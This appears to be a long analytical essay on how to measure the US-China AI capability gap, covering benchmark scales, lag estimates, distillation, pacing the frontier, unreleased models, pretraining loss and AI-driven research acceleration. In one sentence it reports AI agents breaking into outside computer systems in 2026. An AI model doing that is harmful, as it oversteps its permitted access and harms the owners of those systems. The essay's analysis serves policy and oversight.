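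The single score doesn't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The IRT formula gives the model with the higher overall score a better chance on every task, yet DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine benchmarks despite scoring 199 points lower overall. Chance may explain some of those results, since the differences were small.

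*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which statisticians designed the standard IRT tools. The abilities of AI models may also bunch together instead of spreading out smoothly. CAISI's margin of 28 points doesn't include the error from choosing the wrong benchmarks or forcing several abilities onto one scale.

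### Is there a scale at all?

In his August 2026 essay *General capability*, Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which equal steps represent equal amounts. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. Benchmark scores don't have equal steps like these, and better tests would not solve this problem.

Lewis objects that IRT supplies the missing scale only by making an assumption that sets the distances between models. It assumes an S-shaped curve, σ, which determines how far apart two models are when one scores 27% and the other 88%. A different curve would give a different distance, and the data can't easily show which curve is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the benchmark scores just as well. If each benchmark can have a differently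 shaped curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

CAISI's simpler formula does give point differences a fixed meaning, because an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success on every task. This holds only if all the tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, which Epoch's slopes make doubtful. Even then, Lewis argues that the points measure success at answering the questions, not capability itself. For example, a chess program that never loses to people isn't infinitely better than them at chess, even though its odds of winning are enormous.

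One of Lewis's examples uses METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is a modest step. METR's measurements don't show which scale is right.

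The tests also change over time. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He suspects that this, rather than faster progress, might explain why growth in the ECI appears to speed up in 2024, though he says the evidence also fits a real acceleration. New tests could also change the measured gap between countries. If designers add many hard coding tests in a year when Chinese labs are concentrating on coding, China will gain on the index even if its progress in everything else is unchanged.

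This argument is strong against claims about how fast China is catching up. A fall in the gap from 9% to 6% and then to 3% doesn't show that China made equal progress in both periods, even if Bloomberg Intelligence calculated all three figures the same way. The argument is much weaker against rankings. Lewis finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, and he accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 on eight of CAISI's nine benchmarks and tied on the ninth, and rescaling the scores can't reverse that.

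The dispute over DeepSeek V4 is about order, so the lack of an interval scale doesn't explain it either. Whether the model belongs beside Opus 4.6 or beside GPT-5 depends on the choice of tasks. CAISI itself complains that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they have measured. Lewis recommends asking narrower questions, and the July evaluation shows how this could work. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. A government worried about cyberattacks can use that result without deciding how much hacking should count towards AGI.

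## What does it mean to be some number of months behind?

Few people could say what 460 points on CAISI's scale means in practice, so public estimates usually convert the gap between American and Chinese models into time. The lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability. Analysts calculate it in two ways, which can give quite different answers for the same models.

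### From points to months

The simpler way is to look up when the leader first reached the follower's score. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.05. The first American model to beat that was OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April and scored 146.76, so Kimi was 6.7 months behind. Kimi's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 142.46 to 146.93, so the lag could be anywhere from 4.9 to 6.9 months even if the American scores are exactly right.

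The other way is to divide the gap in points by the leader's rate of progress. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, the best American model was GPT-5 Pro, with 150.33 points, 5.28 more than Kimi. The best American score had been rising by about 13 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equaled 4.9 months of progress. Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.99 points, and the same calculation would have given more than eight months.

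Dividing by a rate also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes. Looking up a date needs only the order of the models and their release dates, so his objection barely affects it. But a model that is ahead of every earlier one has no date to look up, so division is the only option.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was such a model. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its earlier leading models on AECI, its own version of the index, and found a trend of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line:

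$$\frac{5.8 \text{ points}}{13.6 \text{ points a year}} \approx 0.43 \text{ years}$$

That means the model arrived about five months earlier than the trend predicted. If the trend were twice as steep, the same 5.8 points would equal only about two and a half months. A trend fitted to only eight models can change a lot when one more is added. On Epoch's index, scaling01 put Anthropic's rate of progress at 18.1 points a year without Mythos Preview and 25 with it.

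### The same lag, a bigger difference

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in capability grows. If the leader gains 8 points a year and the follower is seven months behind, the gap is 4.7 points. If the leader's progress then speeds up by 90%, the follower keeps its old pace for another seven months, until it reaches the point where the leader sped up. By then the gap is 8.9 points, but the lag is still seven months.

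Something like this may have happened. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, and scores rose roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models.

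The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on those conditions. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. In those two subjects, a constant lag in months has therefore probably meant a growing difference in capability, but the evidence for this is much weaker elsewhere. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, Epoch AI reports.

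A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones through most of 2025, but only 4 to 7 months behind by July 2026. The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5. If closed models were improving about 45% faster by then, the gap in hacking ability would have been the same. AISI did record some of its largest jumps in spring 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

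### Looking back and looking forward

Most published lags are backward-looking. They are based on past results and measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A policymaker may care more about the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That lag is a forecast that depends on the follower's future chips, researchers and methods.

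scaling01 calculated both for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Its ECI score of about 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which gives a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward lag, scaling01 extended the trends of Chinese developers to see when they would reach 161 points, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. Moonshot's trend got there on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of 7.1 to 10.6 months. The trend for China's best models overall got there in March 2027, after 11 months.

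These forward figures start from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it had about five months to go, not 8.6.

| Estimate, 2026 | What it compares | Result | Which lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months | Backward |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 with American models, on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Backward |
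| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 with American models, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Backward |
| scaling01, July | Moonshot's and Zhipu's trends with Mythos Preview, on the ECI | 8.6 and 8.8 months | Forward |
| scaling01, July | China's overall trend with Mythos Preview, on the ECI | 11 months | Forward |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, on hacking | About 4 months | Backward |

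The December figure comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares a Chinese model released in October with an American one released in June. The two models performed similarly on three simulated networks, and neither completed AISI's hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

The backward estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. If current trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on that index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

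A single model's lag can vary just as much between subjects. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), which makes the headline defensible for that skill. The headline is wrong for mathematics, because Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems.

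Other figures are predictions of the future backward lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States tightens its controls on chips and distillation. This prediction is compatible with a lag of four months today.

### Borrowed progress

Ahmed's warning assumes that Chinese developers depend partly on American technology. If they do, the lag measures their access to that technology as well as their own ability. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, describes Chinese efforts to make up for a shortage of computing power by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and distilling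 American models on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping both, so its account needs support from other evidence.

Training on a stronger model's answers can transfer much of its ability. Developers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which uses about as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's R1, on R1's answers. It scored 62% on a science test, compared with 72% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version trained the same way scored only 34%. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

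Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute. That can be converted into time using the rates of algorithmic progress estimated for the whole field. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, and methods improve sixfold a year, it is worth

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 6} \approx 0.61 \text{ years}$$

or about seven months of better methods. At the ends of Epoch's 80% range for algorithmic progress, it is worth 19 months or just over three. The effect on the lag would be smaller, because the leader also advances by using more compute each year. Even so, without distillation a lag of five months could plausibly be closer to ten.

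The effect may be smaller than this, because distilled models tend to do best on the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to run for itself.

The effect of distillation is also hard to find in the record of Chinese progress. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, and considered distillation as a cause. But catching up may be easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. Chinese developers may also have trained specifically for the skills that the index tests.

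Kimi K3's weakness in hacking was another possible clue. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the newest leading American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this supported the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled a model from Anthropic. Distillation could explain the weakness because American companies restrict what their public models will do in hacking, so a copier would have less to learn from. But Moonshot may simply have given hacking a low priority. Its next model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks only three months later, so the weakness was either temporary or limited to certain kinds of hacking.

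American officials give distillation more weight than people close to the Chinese companies do. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about it in September 2026. Reuters reported in November that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, citing one unnamed official. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* also lists it alongside new model designs and engineering skill. The more modest view fits the technical evidence better, since DeepSeek has published methods of its own and Epoch doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

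American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. This saves them money but does little to explain the American lead, because the leading American models are ahead of the Chinese ones.

Chips may matter as much as distillation. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Longer intervals would increase the lag even if each new model were as competitive as before. Suppose Moonshot is five months behind at each release and the leader improves steadily. With six months between releases, its lag rises to 11 months just before the next one and averages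 eight. With a year between releases, it rises to 17 and averages 11. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's if other Chinese companies released good models in the meantime.

### If the leader slowed down

After several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the frontier, meaning that companies would develop new models more slowly than they could. An obvious objection is that China would catch up. A common reply is that if China is seven months behind, America can lose a few months and still be ahead.

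tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on LessWrong from 1 December, reject this comparison. They ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down without a deal with China. The answer depends on where Chinese capability comes from. Some of it is homegrown, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and would keep improving. The rest is derived from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help that American models give to Chinese engineers. Much of this second part would slow down along with the leader.

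A simple model shows how much the mix matters. Let L be the leader's score and F the follower's. The follower gains h points a year from its own work, plus an amount from borrowing that grows with the distance to the leader:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = h + k(L - F)$$

Here k measures how strongly the follower benefits from borrowing. If the leader gains g points a year, the gap settles at (g − h)/k points. Suppose three followers are each six months, or 7.5 points, behind a leader gaining 15 points a year, and the leader then halves its pace.

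| Follower's own progress (h) | Benefit from borrowing (k) | Lag before the slowdown | What happens after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points a year | 2.0 | 6 months | The lag stays at 6 months |
| 6 points a year | 1.2 | 6 months | The lag shrinks towards 2 months |
| 12 points a year | 0.4 | 6 months | The follower overtakes after about 15 months |

The numbers are invented, and real borrowing is less regular than this. But a backward lag of six months is compatible with all three outcomes, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't show which one to expect. The leader can also affect the result by making borrowing harder. If it halved k for the follower in the middle row, the lag would settle at four months instead of two. tilmanr and Schaeffer concentrate on distillation because it may contribute a lot and they think it is relatively easy to reduce.

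The essay *America First*, published in August 2026, considers whether China might be close to the top row. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models could slow both countries without a treaty. It adds that Chinese developers can distill only the models they can use, so American companies might keep their lead by holding back public releases while continuing internal research. It admits that the evidence for the link is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and proposes that someone measure how much of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of American models. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share.

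*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research group Forethought, bases its comparison on chips instead. It estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, the American laboratory's research might be about 1.9 times as fast. It could then slow to just over half its full speed and still keep pace with its rival. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) likewise argues that people who expect pacing to let China win the race misjudge China's capabilities.

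The nine-to-one ratio is probably too high. ChinaTalk's central estimate, which includes smuggled and rented chips, implies a ratio of about five to one. Parrack also considers a case in which China pools its companies' chips in one project and the United States cannot. Comparing individual laboratories would then understate China's research speed. Parrack concedes that a lead in models is worth little if China can steal the models, since a successful theft could remove most of the lag overnight.

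## What can a laboratory or government hide about its standing?

Public estimates of how far China trails the United States compare models that companies have released. A released model shows only the minimum a company is capable of, because the company may have a better one it hasn't released. Rivals have to guess at each other's unreleased models from whatever the companies choose to disclose.

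### Models kept inside the company

OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It released the model in March 2023, so for seven months outsiders could judge the company only by its weaker models.

In December 2026 Anthropic published data on three models that it had not released. 机器之心 gives their scores on AECI, the company's own version of Epoch's index:

| Model | Released? | AECI |
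|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | No | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | No | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | No | 186.3 |

A model that Anthropic had in September scored higher than anything it had released by early December, at least two months later. The September model's lead over Fable 5.2, the best released model, is 2.4 points, which is within the usual error of such indices. The November model's 6.9-point lead is more convincing. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, and at that pace a 6.9-point lead equals about two months of progress.

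OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November, but Anthropic has no AECI score for it. Nobody can tell from the published figures which company has the better unreleased model.

Outsiders know much less about unreleased models in China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, so it presumably had working versions of the second model some time before October. How long Chinese companies hold their models back affects the estimated lag as much as how long American ones do:

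$$\text{lag between laboratories} = \text{lag between releases} + \text{American delay} - \text{Chinese delay}$$

Suppose Chinese releases are four months behind American ones. If American companies hold models back for two months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real lag is six months. If Chinese companies instead hold theirs back for five months, the real lag is one month.

Scores for unreleased models are also weaker evidence than scores for released ones, because customers can't check them. Even the comparison of released models above is slightly uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on AECI in that comparison, three points below Fable 5.2.

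### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a more basic internal measure, the pretraining loss of 13 models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This loss shows how badly each model predicted unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is attractive because a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and because it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmark scores do.

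Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester records the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text and averages the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Loss fell from 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.761 for its GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%. The unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, which corresponds to about 48%.

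Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast as before. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the models' ECI scores. The earlier period was also unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

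Some of the flatness may come from OpenAI's measurements. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The newer tokenizer generally fits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was and the "seven times" would be too high, though the fall since February would still be real.

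The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that models may have improved faster on OpenAI's test than in general, because the test measured loss on computer code and developers have been training their models on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this by measuring the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and other material. The three results correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of code doesn't matter much. But the correlations were sometimes weaker between individual datasets, and OpenAI used only one small dataset.

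### When loss and capability diverge

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI, a measure of capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either model but scored 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

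Ivanov estimates how much progress does not show up in a model's loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year with newer releases (95% range 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to closed models, but it would be surprising if later training contributed nothing to their progress.

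Loss is even less useful for comparing companies. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but we can't tell from these figures which model is better. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. In *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one of them calls this code a very good test because the company knows that "it is not out there", so no model can have memorised it.

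Two companies could use the same text and get different losses per token. Suppose their models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,200, the loss per token is 0.90 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. That difference is slightly larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra.

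Testers can solve both problems when they have the models. Ivanov ran all 19 models on the same text and corrected for differences in their tokenizers. Anyone can therefore measure the pretraining loss of a Chinese model whose developer has published its base version, whether or not the developer approves. American companies mostly keep their base models private, so a Chinese analyst has to rely on the figures those companies choose to publish.

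### How much of the research does AI do?

A laboratory that uses AI to improve AI could pull ahead quickly, and almost all the evidence would be internal. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its own AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and another company could define the difference between leading and assisting differently.

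Anthropic had published other internal figures earlier in the year. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–25. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it run about 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that they came days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

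METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is the best outside check so far. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

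METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

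Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the key evidence, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR could disclose the removals and identify which findings depended on the missing material. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR writes that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

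Outsiders can still check whether the published claims are consistent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the claim that the pace of progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Because progress also comes from more computing power, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier discoveries come first. That is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

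The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each step is a rough assumption and people judge their own productivity poorly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

### Just under two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its models are improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

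Anthropic was less definite in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that it had passed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

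The public could get a misleading impression without anyone lying. METR's later estimate from AECI scores was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish a company just below the threshold from one well above it. A company could therefore describe itself either way without contradicting the data.

Even small errors can favour the company that makes them. Anthropic's February report used a staff survey to support its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

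### Why rivals don't simply tell each other

Two governments that disagree about who is ahead could, in principle, compare their evidence. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why states often don't. War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

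Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If both think the first country has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 60 − 20 = 40 from a war and its rival expects 40 − 20 = 20. Any settlement that gives the first country between 40 and 80 is then better for both than war. But if the first country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and its rival thinks that chance is only 30%, the first will accept no less than 60 and the second will give up no more than 50, so no peaceful division satisfies both.

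The stronger country can't convince a rival by announcing its strength, because a weak country would say the same thing to get better terms. Proving its strength can also destroy its advantage. In one of Fearon's examples, before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not show Russia how well it expected to fight without compromising its plans.

A laboratory or government that reveals evidence of its AI capability may help its rivals. Anthropic kept METR's evidence from the public to avoid helping its competitors, and Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A government could most convincingly prove a breakthrough in training by revealing the method, but a rival could then copy it.

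The incentive to overstate AI capability is strongest when a company is seeking investment. Investors pay for expected progress and, like foreign governments, can't test an unreleased model. States might exaggerate to deter an attack or gain leverage in negotiations. A claim to have AGI would be especially hard to disprove because there is no agreed test for it.

A company can also understate its capabilities to avoid alarming the public, triggering its own safety commitments or inviting regulation. A Chinese laboratory that revealed an unexpectedly strong model might provoke tighter American controls on chips and distillation. If it had trained the model on smuggled chips, it would have even more reason to say little.

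Limits on a particular measure would give developers a further reason to understate it. Kaplan argues that they could easily make their pretraining loss look worse than it is without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of a run. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, but it could still be highly capable. A bad loss figure does a company almost no commercial harm, because customers don't choose products by their loss. To lower its score on a broad index of capability, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

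Rivals could learn to discount claims if everyone exaggerated, but the same claim can serve opposite purposes. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which could excite investors and also alarm regulators. An outsider who doesn't know which audience mattered more to the company can't tell whether to adjust the claim up or down.

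A claim is more credible when whoever makes it could be punished for lying. A company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks lawsuits, so the filing deserves more weight than an executive's remark at a product launch. OpenAI's loss curve is harder to judge. Publishing an accurate curve reveals information to competitors, while a false one would not, and outsiders can't tell the difference without access to the models and the test data.

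### Selling a model reveals it

Competition limits how much companies can hide. A laboratory can't sell a model it keeps secret, and it may lose customers to a rival that has released a better one. Epoch AI attributes some of OpenAI's decisions about how to train GPT-5 to market pressure, including Anthropic's lead in coding. Competitors and foreign governments can test a model on the first day it is for sale.

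This pressure probably explains why the known delays at American companies last months rather than years. It also supports Kaplan's argument that capability is harder to understate than loss, but only for models on the market. Nobody outside a company would notice if it deliberately under-tested a model it never intended to sell.

The pressure to release new models may weaken as AI takes over more of the research. A company with limited computing power has to choose between serving a new model to customers and using it to develop the next one, and releasing the model also exposes it to distillation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested waiting several days after training a new frontier model before using it in capability research, to give evaluators time to test it. The proposal makes sense only if laboratories would otherwise start using such models almost immediately, well before customers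 see them.

A secret state project would have no customers or investors to satisfy, so it could keep a model hidden for years unless its purpose required others to know about it. Deterrence does require this, because a capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists. A project meant for espionage or a surprise cyberattack would benefit from complete secrecy.

Such a project would still need chips and researchers, and the best ones already work on commercial models, so outsiders might notice if they disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. An American analyst might likewise become suspicious if a leading Chinese laboratory stopped releasing models. But the laboratory could instead have run short of computing power, which Moonshot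 reportedly fears might happen to it.

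## Why might uncertainty about standing favour worst-case assumptions?

A government that sees a rival's laboratory fall silent may have to respond before it knows why. It could make a worst-case assumption and plan as if the rival's capability were at the dangerous end of the plausible range. Fear or politics can lead to such an assumption, but so can a calm comparison of the possible harms.

### The security dilemma

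The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). States have no higher authority to protect them, so each tries to become strong enough to protect itself. When one state grows stronger, the others become less secure, which "compels them to prepare for the worst". Even if no state wants a war, the others build up their own power in response, and the first state ends up feeling no safer.

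Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being the only one to hold back. A state that could survive being cheated has time and room for error, so it can wait for clear evidence before it responds, while a state that could not survive has to react to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not.

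Leaders who don't understand the dilemma think they can "play it safe" by arming, because they consider only the financial cost and forget that the rival will respond. They may also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

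A new data centre, like a new railway, can leave a rival unsure of its purpose. A government may build it to protect a narrow lead, but its rival sees only more computing power, which would be just as useful for an attempt at dominance.

### When to accelerate

Suppose a government believes its country is ahead in the race to AGI, but isn't certain. It can speed up its AI programme or keep its present pace. If it speeds up when the country was ahead, it suffers a needless loss, C. If it keeps its pace when the country was behind, its rival gets to AGI first, and it suffers a loss, L.

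| | Country is really ahead | Country is really behind |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | C | 0 |
| Keeps its pace | 0 | L |

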